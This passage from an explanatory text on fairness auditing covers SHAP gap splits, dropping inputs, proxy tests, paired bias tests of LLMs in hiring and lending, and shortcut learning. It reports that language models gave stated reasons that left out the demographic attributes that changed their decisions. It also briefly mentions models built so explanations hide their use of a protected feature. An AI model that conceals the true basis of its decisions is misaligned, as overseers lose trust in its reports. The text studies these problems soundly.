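The gaps in A and B have different sources, even though the two models looked interchangeable on approvals. Income and payment history contribute the same 0.05 to the gap in all three models. The rest of A's gap comes from the postcode, and most of the rest of B's comes from the application channel. The lender would therefore have to justify using the postcode if it wanted to keep A, or the application channel if it wanted to keep B.

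### Limits of the split

The split concerns average scores, but a lender approves individuals, so the split can't replace the approval counts. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) points out that positive and negative parts can cancel, so a model with no overall gap may still favour one group on income and the other on payment history. Approval rates can also differ when every part of the gap is zero. Suppose two inputs each add or subtract 0.1 with equal probability in both groups, so that neither input contributes to the gap. In the first group the two inputs always have the same sign, so scores are 0.2 above or below the baseline. In the second they always have opposite signs, so every score is exactly at the baseline. With a cut-off 0.1 above the baseline, the model approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

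As with single predictions, the result depends on which version of SHAP the lender uses. The earlier model relies on income alone, so if the groups differ by 0.4 on income and 0.5 on the postcode score, the gap in mean score is 0.4. The version that treats the inputs as independent assigns all of this gap to income. The version that keeps their correlation of 0.9 assigns 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 to the postcode score, which is more than half of the gap.

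Even with the right version, the split describes the model, not real-world causes. The 0.07 for A means that its use of postcodes lowers the protected group's average score by that much relative to the reference group's. It does not mean that living in a certain place makes people default, or that the protected group would repay more often if it lived elsewhere. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) objects that such splits ignore how the inputs influence each other. If jobs are scarce in some postcodes, for example, part of the 0.03 for income is an effect of place. The paper proposes dividing the gap among causal paths instead, but this requires knowing which inputs affect which, and the lender rarely does.

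Nor does the 0.07 predict what would happen if the lender removed the postcode and retrained the model.

### Dropping the input behind the gap

Many lenders take this step. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US consumer finance. Most of those who described their method for reducing disparities relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model.

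FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, tested the approach with Stanford professors Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess in a study from 2022 and 2023. They used data from a national credit bureau on just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would seriously default on a card or go bankrupt within two years. The bureau's data did not include race, so the team inferred it from surnames and addresses and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants.

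The team built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs, while the boosted trees and a larger neural network used all 652. The team measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The four models scored between 0.80 and 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Seven companies that sell tools for explaining models took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Four also contributed their own models, and the researchers added some open-source tools. The first task was to name the ten inputs that contributed most to each model's disparity, and six companies did so. The second was to propose less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that serve the same business need with a smaller disparity, and five responded.

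Many of the lists from the first task were good. To check them, the team reweighted the applicants until both groups had the same distribution of an input named on the list, then remeasured the adverse impact ratio. For the boosted trees, equalising one named input raised the ratio by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for an input picked at random. Equalising the top three raised it by 24 points, compared with 10. When the team equalised a single input, tools that used SHAP beat the random choice 98% of the time, compared with 19% for tools that ignored how much the model relied on each input.

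Acting on the lists was much less successful. Two companies proposed dropping the inputs most closely related to the disparity. On the boosted trees, the better proposals reduced the disparity but lowered accuracy a lot, and the worst lowered accuracy without reducing the disparity.

### Automated search

Three other methods searched for fairer models automatically, without first identifying which inputs drove the disparity. The researchers' own method trained the algorithm to minimise a weighted sum of prediction error and disparity, and changing the weight produced a range of models. A second method combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which another model looks for disparities during training and feeds the result back. The third tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using race, and left the lender to measure the fairness of the results.

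These searches typically raised the adverse impact ratio by about 10 percentage points and lowered the AUC by about 2.5 points. The approval rates below are for the boosted trees and the fairest alternative from each search, assuming the lender approves everyone whose predicted default risk is at most 20%. The ratios are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Model | Minority applicants approved | Non-minority applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
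|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Fairest from one search | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Fairest from another | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Fairest from the third | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

Some of this improvement comes from approving more people. The ratio rises in any of these models when the lender relaxes its cut-off, and the last model in the table approves many more applicants from both groups. The model above it is more impressive because it leaves the non-minority approval rate unchanged. All three models also approved more minority applicants who went on to default, raising that rate by 7 to 16 percentage points.

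A loss of 2.5 AUC points may also be too large for the models to count as equally accurate. Some lenders interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues accepted no loss of performance, while others trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. A lender with a narrow tolerance could pick a model from the menu that is closer to the starting point, but the gain in fairness would probably be smaller.

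The improvements held up on a second sample, in which the minority share rose from about 20% to 28% and default rates were higher. The automated methods still improved the ratio by about 10 points but lowered AUC by about 3. When the team withheld race from that sample, reaching the same level of fairness lowered AUC by another one or two points.

The study is good evidence that using a list of drivers does not reliably produce a fairer model. It is weaker evidence that dropping inputs never works, because it tested only two companies' proposals on the researchers' own models, and the data provider hid the names of some inputs. An analyst who knew what every input meant might have chosen better. Dropping inputs did improve the logistic regression in some cases, but there the researchers had automatically selected replacements from the full set of inputs, which amounts to a small search.

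### Evidence from later studies

Later work mostly supports searching for fairer models. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) found that systematic searches on the Adult data produced models with smaller disparities, and that the reductions persisted on unseen cases. On the German credit data, the reductions were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because there were only 1,000 applicants and the initial disparity was tiny.

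Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested debiasing methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Adversarial debiasing brought the adverse impact ratio to 0.84, with an AUC of 0.765. Weighting some training cases more than others brought the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 1.1 points. A similar reweighting had almost no effect in the FinRegLab study, perhaps because the company that proposed it supplied only four weights.

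The two studies had different results for complex models. Alcarva's neural network had a worse ratio than the logistic regression, 0.58 against 0.67, while in the FinRegLab data the larger neural network was the fairest of the four models on this measure. A lender therefore can't infer fairness from the type of model and has to measure it.

The practitioners Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed had largely lost faith in dropping inputs from complex models. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. Many of the firms in the sample still used the method, though, and the sample left out small lenders.

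### Why other inputs take over

Dropping an input fails when other inputs carry the same information. The two-input example shows how. Suppose the best prediction of repayment is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, with income (X1) and the postcode score (X2) correlated at 0.9 as before. The reference group is 0.4 higher on income and 0.5 higher on the postcode score, so the gap in mean score is

0.5(0.4) + 0.5(0.5) = 0.45

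The split treats the inputs as independent and assigns 0.25 of the 0.45 gap, more than half, to the postcode score. But dropping that score and retraining the model on income alone reduces the gap by less than a sixth, to 0.38, rather than to the 0.20 the lender might expect. The retrained model also uses income as a proxy for the missing postcode score, so the weight on income rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5(0.9) = 0.95, and the new gap is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

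Dropping an input from a linear model removes only the part of that input that the others cannot predict. Here that part is X2 − 0.9·X1. The groups differ on it by 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, and multiplying by X2's weight of 0.5 gives the 0.07 by which the gap fell. The unpredictable part has a variance of 0.19, so the model also loses 0.5² × 0.19 = 0.0475 of its original explained variance of 0.95, or about 5%. If the other inputs predict the dropped one perfectly, dropping it doesn't change the model's predictions. If they predict it badly, the lender loses accuracy, and the gap shrinks only to the extent that the groups differ on the unpredictable part.

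Dropping a feature can even widen the gap. If the groups differed by 0.5 on income and 0.4 on the postcode score, the original gap would again be 0.45, but retraining on income alone would raise it to 0.475.

When one of the 652 inputs is dropped, another can nearly always take its place, because many of them measure the same debts and late payments. This also explains why the FinRegLab lists could pass the reweighting test and still be a poor guide to which inputs to drop. Equalising the number of bankruptcies between two groups also brings their records of late payment closer together, whereas deleting the bankruptcy column leaves those records unchanged. FinRegLab's overview of the project, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), accordingly warns against treating one input in a correlated cluster as the sole driver.

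*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) suggests that the lender keep the model as it is and give every applicant the same value for the problematic input. Because the model isn't retrained, the weights on other inputs can't grow to compensate. On the German credit data, a decision tree initially failed a test for equal approval rates between men and women. It passed when the analysts fixed any one of six inputs at a suitable value, though with so few applicants, passing is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

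A model can also have a smaller gap in mean score than another without producing fairer approvals. In the two-input example, holding the postcode score fixed leaves a score of 0.5·X1 plus a constant, and the gap falls to 0.20, as expected from the split. But this score ranks applicants in the same order as the retrained model's 0.95·X1. A lender that approves a fixed number of people would approve the same ones under both, so the adverse impact ratio would be identical.

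Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, studied fairness through prediction errors in US mortgage data. They removed inputs one by one from four types of model and concluded that the unfairness reflected differences between the groups throughout the lending data, rather than any single input or algorithm.

### Uses for a list of drivers

Defenders of explanations can reply that knowing the drivers is useful even when dropping them doesn't help. This seems right, and our lender can use this knowledge in at least three ways.

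One decision for the lender is whether it can justify an input. US lenders commonly review whether each input has an understandable connection to creditworthiness, and payment history passes such a review more easily than a postcode. Model C is tied with A on accuracy, and postcodes contribute nothing to C's gap, so the lender would struggle to argue that it needs A's use of postcodes for accuracy. The lender needs both the split and a tied alternative to make this comparison.

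Explanations can also help find mistakes in the data. Suppose an old system recorded every late payment by app customers as a default. Model B would learn that people who apply through the app are bad risks, and if protected applicants use the app more often, their scores would suffer. The ratio of 0.72 doesn't show the cause, but the 0.05 for the application channel gives the lender a reason to check its records channel by channel. A real example of a suspicious input is telephone ownership in the German credit data. It was one of the six inputs that could change the tree's test result, but it had little connection with either repayment or sex. An analyst should want to know why the model used it.

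The drivers can also suggest new candidates. A lender may be able to replace an input with one that measures the same risk more directly, as many did when they replaced income alone with the ratio of debt to income. In A, the postcode may be standing in for how reliably people pay their rent, and the lender could collect rent records instead. It could also remove a whole group of related inputs at once, so that fewer of the remaining inputs could take over their role, though this would probably reduce accuracy more. An engineer in the interviews described a compliance team that told modellers to change a model but did not let them see the fairness analysis, so they did not know what to change. A list of drivers would have given them somewhere to start. The lender would still have to train each new candidate, check that it is tied with the others and count its approvals, since the split for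 the old model does not predict the gap in the new one.

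## Finding out whether a model relies on a protected feature

None of the lender's three models takes race as an input. But the postcode accounts for 0.07 of the gap in model A's mean scores, and postcodes often carry information about race. Saying that A "relies on race" could mean that it takes race as an input (direct use), uses another input as a stand-in for race (proxy use), or makes decisions that differ by race (an outcome difference). Each can occur without the other two, and no single test detects all of them.

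### Direct use, proxy use and outcome differences

Suppose a model reads each applicant's sex, then scores men on their savings and women on their years in employment. Suppose also that the two inputs are unrelated and that men and women have the same spread of both, so neither input carries information about sex. If the model approves everyone above the median on the input it uses for them, it approves half of the men and half of the women. The model uses sex directly, without a proxy, and produces no difference in approval rates. Yet half of all applicants would get the opposite decision if their file recorded the other sex, because they are above the median on one input and below it on the other. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a similar case in which two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the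 model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other.

Proxy use is harder to define, because almost every input carries a little information about race or sex. The test is whether the model uses the input for that information. Suppose a protected group and a reference group of equal size live in two areas, with four fifths of the protected group in the south and four fifths of the reference group in the north. For reasons missing from the lender's file, 18% of protected applicants and 8% of reference applicants default, wherever they live. The default rate is then 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 8% = 16% in the south and 10% in the north. A model without access to group membership will learn to rate southern applicants as riskier, although area makes no difference to repayment among people of the same group.

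This does not always lead to different approval rates. Suppose the model deducts 10 points for living in the south and another 10 for a recent change of job. Four fifths of the reference group and one fifth of the protected group have recently changed jobs. If living in the south and changing jobs are unrelated within each group, 16% of each group lose no points, 68% lose 10 and 16% lose 20. The approval rates are then equal at any cut-off, but the protected group would do better if the model ignored where applicants live.

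Outcomes can also differ between groups when a model doesn't rely on the protected feature. If income predicts repayment equally well within each group and the protected group earns less, a model that uses only income will approve fewer protected applicants. Model C is roughly like this. It gives no weight to postcodes or the application channel, but its adverse impact ratio is still 0.85.

Real inputs often fall between these cases. Fisher and colleagues give the example of prior convictions for minor offences, which may help to predict reoffending but may also be a proxy for race because arrest rates for such offences are disproportionate. *PopResume* (2026) tries to separate the two roles in résumé screening by splitting the gap between groups into a part that runs through job-relevant qualifications and a part that runs through demographic proxies. This requires data in which the researchers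 control both kinds of attribute, but real résumé collections usually don't even record applicants' demographics.

### Changing or shuffling the protected feature

The simplest test for direct use is to change the protected feature in an applicant's file, keep everything else the same and compare the two scores. This reveals the problem with the model that scores men on savings and women on employment. The analyst should compare scores as well as decisions, since a change in score alters the decision only if it crosses the cut-off.

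A, B and C would all pass this test, because none of them uses the protected feature as an input, so changing it cannot change their scores. The test therefore would not show whether A relies on postcodes. A stricter standard, *counterfactual fairness*, requires the prediction to stay the same when the protected feature changes along with everything it causally affects. To apply it, the lender would have to guess which postcode an applicant would have had as a member of another group.

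Permutation importance, which shuffles the feature among applicants, gives one figure for the whole model. But it measures lost accuracy, and a model can use a feature without becoming more accurate. If savings and years in employment predict repayment equally well for both sexes, shuffling sex in the example leaves the expected loss unchanged. The ratio of the loss after shuffling to the loss before is then exactly 1, which normally means no reliance, even though sex decides the outcome for half of the applicants. Fisher and colleagues mention an alternative that would detect this reliance by measuring how much the predictions change, whether or not the loss does.

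An analyst can also shuffle suspected proxies, one at a time or as a block. Shuffling correlated inputs creates unrealistic applicants, so Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version that swaps an input only between people who match on all the others. In the two-input example with income and a postcode score, this lowers model m's measured reliance on income from 3.4 to about 1.3, and on the postcode score from 1.2 to about 1.07. The conditional version counts only the information that an input doesn't share with the others. This is a disadvantage for finding proxies, because a model may use a postcode for exactly the information it shares with other inputs. Close matches are also rare when there are many inputs, so the analyst usually needs extra assumptions to estimate conditional reliance.

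### Two kinds of SHAP

As the two-input example showed, SHAP can give a nonzero value to an input that the model never uses if the calculation keeps the correlations between inputs. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call this the observational version of SHAP, and they call the version that treats inputs as independent the interventional version. The two versions can differ in the same way on a protected feature.

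Suppose a model scores applicants by area alone, with 1 for the north and 0 for the south, and the two groups are the same as before. The average score is 0.5. A protected applicant who lives in the north gets a score of 1, so the applicant's SHAP values have to add up to the difference, 0.5.

With the correlation kept, the order matters. If race comes first, the expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the protected group's average, and revealing the area then raises it to 1. If the area comes first, the score goes straight to 1, and revealing race changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives these values:

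| Version | Area | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation kept | 0.65 | −0.15 |

The first row correctly shows which features the model uses. In the second row, the −0.15 for race reflects only the low average score of other people in the applicant's group, though it could be misread as showing that race counted against an applicant who got the highest possible score.

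The calculation works for any model that does not read the protected feature G. Treat all the inputs that the model does read as a single input. Revealing G first moves the expected score from the overall average to the group's average, and revealing G last has no effect, so

φ_G = ½ ( E[f | G] − E[f] )

When the correlation is kept, the value for race is therefore half the distance between the group's mean score and the overall mean. For the lender, whose protected group makes up a fifth of applicants, the value is −0.048 for model A, −0.044 for B and −0.02 for C. Chen and colleagues suggest this version as a way to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that the developer excluded. It responds to such dependence, but also to an ordinary difference in income, which is why C's value is below zero. The lender already knew the gaps in mean score, so it learns little more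 from these figures.

Chen and colleagues argue, with support from experiments, that the choice between the versions depends on the question. Using loan data from LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking that treated inputs as independent, because the other ranking can include inputs the model doesn't use, and resetting those has no effect. They also simulated a response to cancer drugs that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The version that kept the correlations found more of the 40, since a sparse model may use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the one that affects the response.

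A lender that wants to know which inputs its model uses should therefore treat the inputs as independent, though researchers disagree about this method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites one team that recommends it for almost every purpose and another that rejects it for risk management, because it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur and can give implausibly large values to highly correlated inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both this method and the alternative, which keeps the correlations between inputs. Keeping them can help expose redlining, in which a lender uses neighbourhood as a substitute for race, but the analyst then has to model how all the inputs are related, and errors in that model affect the values.

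### Predicting the protected feature from the other inputs

An analyst can check whether proxies are available by training a second model to predict the protected feature from the remaining inputs. If this model does much better than guessing, the remaining inputs contain information about the protected feature, so deleting that feature does not remove all the information about it.

Text often reveals protected features even after identifying fields are removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 résumés without the fields that employers usually redact, and kept the declared languages identical across versions. The remaining prose revealed demographic information at an overall rate of 0.757. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymised résumés for Singapore. Mentions of languages helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies and activities helped them infer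 gender.

However, the test uses only the data, so it gives the same result for models A, B and C. It can show that the application channel predicts race, but not that B uses the channel and A does not. To show that, the lender needs to measure how much each model relies on the channel, for example with permutation importance or the independent version of SHAP. Failure to predict race is also weak evidence that no proxy exists, because a better predictor might succeed.

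Once the lender has found an input that predicts race and has weight in the model, it can check whether the input also predicts repayment among people of the same race. In the two-area example the input would not, since each group has the same default rate in both areas. If A's postcode score passed this check, the lender could argue that the score measures something about credit risk.

### The least and greatest reliance among tied models

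Even then, the lender could hardly claim that it needs the postcode for accuracy, because C is equally accurate without it. Fisher and colleagues generalise this comparison with *model class reliance*, the range of reliance on an input among all the models in a Rashomon set. If MR(f) is the permutation ratio of model f, the range is

[ MCR₋(ε), MCR₊(ε) ] = [ min MR(f), max MR(f) ], over all f in R(ε)

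If the maximum is close to 1, no tied model depends much on the input for its accuracy. If the minimum is well above 1, every tied model relies on the input. If the minimum is 1, at least one tied model does not depend on the input for its accuracy.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, but its formula is secret and critics suspected it used proxies for race. The researchers took 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and trained flexible models to reproduce their COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. They set the tolerance at 10% of the loss and measured reliance on two sets of inputs.

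| Inputs shuffled together | Reference model | Least reliance | Greatest reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 |

Some models could therefore reproduce the scores about equally well without race or sex, but none could do so without age, prior offences and the type of charge. Shuffling race and sex raised the loss of any model within the tolerance by at most 56%, or 73% at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies are probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS.

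That conclusion assumes that the class contains an accurate model that relies on race, sex and their unmeasured proxies as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. The researchers' label for the second block, "admissible", also needs care because, as they acknowledge, prior offences can carry information about race.

The range depends on the tolerance. In the two-input example, the best model that ignores the postcode score has a squared error 9.5% above the lowest possible. The minimum reliance on postcodes would therefore be 1 with a tolerance of 10%, and higher with a tolerance of 5%.

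Proving that an input is dispensable is much easier than proving that it is necessary. To show that postcodes are dispensable, the lender needs only one tied model that ignores them, such as C. To show that they are necessary, it would need to enumerate every tied model, as *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) did for sparse decision trees. On the COMPAS data, the paper found that inputs about prior offences were very important to some of the trees. Estimates from random samples of the trees approached the true range of importance as the samples grew. However, a sample can miss the extremes but never exceed them, so it tends to make the range look too narrow.

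A low minimum for each of several inputs doesn't mean a model could do without all of them at once. In the FICO table from Rudin and colleagues, each of the three inputs has a ratio of 1.01 or less in at least one model, but no model has ratios that low for all three. A lender that wants to remove several suspected proxies should shuffle them as a block, as Fisher and colleagues did with race and sex.

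All these measures depend on the developer not trying to deceive anyone. Rawal and colleagues describe models built so that such explanations don't reveal their use of a protected feature.

### Paired tests of language models in hiring

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applicants. These models read whole documents, so there is no single column for race that an analyst could change or shuffle. The analyst instead writes two versions of an application that differ only in a signal of race or sex, usually the name, and compares the model's decisions. Economists developed this method to test human recruiters.

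Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used it on 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real job postings and asked each model whether to offer a phone screen, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates in which one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. The table gives the difference in callback rates, in percentage points, for five of the models.

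| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White candidates or men. The newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates and women, by up to 3.0 points for race and 5.8 for sex. An employer therefore can't infer the size or direction of a bias from tests of a different model. The study did not measure how well the models picked good candidates, so it doesn't show whether any of them were equally accurate.

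The net gap also understates how often a model's decisions differ within a pair. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of those differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model can react to any change of wording. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found a related pattern, in which a model gave gender and ethnicity very little weight on average but still scored profiles differently depending on the perceived group. As with the model that scored men on savings and women on employment, an average close to zero does not rule out direct use of a protected feature.

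### Reasons the models state

A language model can also give reasons for its decision, and an employer might look there for bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared such reasons with the results of paired tests. The tests used real résumés from information technology, with the names changed to signal race and sex, and every prompt included an instruction against bias.

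In a simple setting, the models treated the two candidates in each pair almost equally. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black candidates and women. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

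Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of race or sex in the reasons that three commercial models with a significant bias gave for their decisions. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before it answers, in a setting where it interviewed Black candidates and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge this in any of those cases.

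In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison and extended it to loans and university admissions. They use a language model to suggest attributes that might matter, produce paired versions of each application and test whether the decisions differ. They count a difference as a hidden bias if it is significant and the tested model cites the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. On 1,336 hiring inputs, they found hidden gender biases in five of seven models and hidden racial biases in five. These biases were mostly 3 to 5 points and in the same directions as those Karvonen and Marks had found.

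One loan case shows how a model's stated reasons can mislead. Two applications had identical finances and differed in one sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing creditworthiness that outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read either answer alone would probably have found it reasonable. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

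Models sometimes mention such attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded many candidate biases because the model mentioned them too often, so we can't tell from their results what share of all biases stays hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention an attribute without admitting that it influenced the decision. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the procedure counted this as citing it.

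Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions, but does not reliably improve them. In one setting from Karvonen and Marks, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no", and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to be highly selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and could increase it in some models. The biases in that study favoured men with Chinese or Caucasian associations over women with Malay or Indian ones, so the pattern in the American tests does not hold everywhere.

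Most of the models in these studies now have newer versions. It makes sense for an employer to run paired tests on the model it intends to use, with its own prompt and job descriptions, and to give the model's stated reasons little weight as evidence of fairness.

### Inspecting internal activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for race or sex in its *activations*, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Karvonen and Marks used them to reduce the bias, in four steps:

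1. Run the model on synthetic texts that signal one group or the other, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescale it and give it a length of one. The result is a direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. During use, move every activation v to that midpoint: v' = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)·u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u.

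If the two groups average 3 and 1 along the direction, the edit moves an activation at 2.7 to the midpoint, 2, and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. On four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The edit also worked when the only signal of race was a candidate's college. Models had favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. This preference alone would be ambiguous, because a college affiliation can reflect things other than race. But the researchers had derived their directions from separate texts about race and gender, and removing those directions reduced the preference. This is fairly good evidence that the models were using the college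 as a proxy for race.

Inspection has a mixed record of detecting bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined credit decisions with two methods. Steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction and observing the effect, showed that demographic information influenced the decisions. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, found no features related to race. The paper suggests that the information may be spread across many features. An auditor who used only sparse autoencoders could have cleared the model by mistake.

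Inspection can also find differences that do not appear in a model's decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction that represents expertise and influences hiring decisions. Positions along it differed by race and gender even where the models' behaviour did not directly reveal a difference. An employer might reasonably worry that a new prompt would make such a difference appear in decisions, as the added company details did for Karvonen and Marks. But finding group information inside a model, like predicting race from a lender's inputs, shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the decisions change.

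*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) warns that someone with the same control over activations could use the internal representation of race to manipulate decisions instead of correcting them.

Inspecting a model's activations therefore works better than reading its stated reasons, provided the researcher also changes them. Karvonen and Marks still needed paired applications to find the bias and to confirm that the edit had worked. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot access its activations, so it has to rely on paired tests alone.

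## Choosing for robustness after deployment

Next year the lender will redesign its application channels. Model B relies on the channel each applicant used, so its accuracy on last year's applicants may be a poor guide to its accuracy on next year's. B may have learned a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts well in the available data but will not hold after deployment.

Held-out data rarely exposes a shortcut because it often contains the same misleading correlations as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). One example was the correlation between the word "Posting" and the posts about atheism.

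### How a shortcut produces a good score

Suppose a shortcut points to the right answer in a share q of cases. A model that leans on it is right 95% of the time when the shortcut is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. (These figures are invented.) Its accuracy is

0.95q + 0.45(1 − q)

With q = 0.8, this comes to 85%. A second model that ignores the shortcut and is right 85% of the time whatever the value of q would tie with it, however large the test set. If conditions change so that the shortcut is right only half the time, the first model's accuracy drops to 70% and the second's stays at 85%.

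Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, produced this effect with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so guessing the animal from the watermark alone would be right 80% of the time. For comparison, they made a balanced version, with the watermark on half of the photographs of each animal, and a version with no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

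| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks that learned the shortcut did better than the others on images like their own training data, so a developer who had only the first column would have chosen one of them. The drop in performance also depended on how the shortcut failed. Scattering the watermark at random lowered performance by 13 points, while removing it lowered performance by only 6.

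### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020 many research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that these networks were recognising where an image came from. Many had learned from COVID-19 images from one source and other images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly.

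The team rebuilt this situation with two datasets. The first combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The second combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, one of 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients and one of 96,270 images of other patients. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although both Spanish collections came from the same region.

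The team checked two other possible causes of the poor results elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The COVID-19 label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, since journals tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease. But performance still dropped when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs.

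The explanations then suggested that the networks were relying partly on features outside the lungs. The team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team also trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also frequently added or removed markers.

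To test the suspicion, the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies them by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which typically had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to its top corners raised the log odds by 6.57. These results are strong evidence that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but they come from individual examples, so they don't measure the average effect.

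In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers usually publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that randomness in training yields "a whole range of models" from one set of directions. DeGrave's team therefore audited hundreds of models. Changing the data made a much larger difference than changing the architecture, which had little effect. A hospital that chose carefully among these models could easily have ended up with the same flaw. It would have done better to collect new data in which each site supplied both positive and negative cases.

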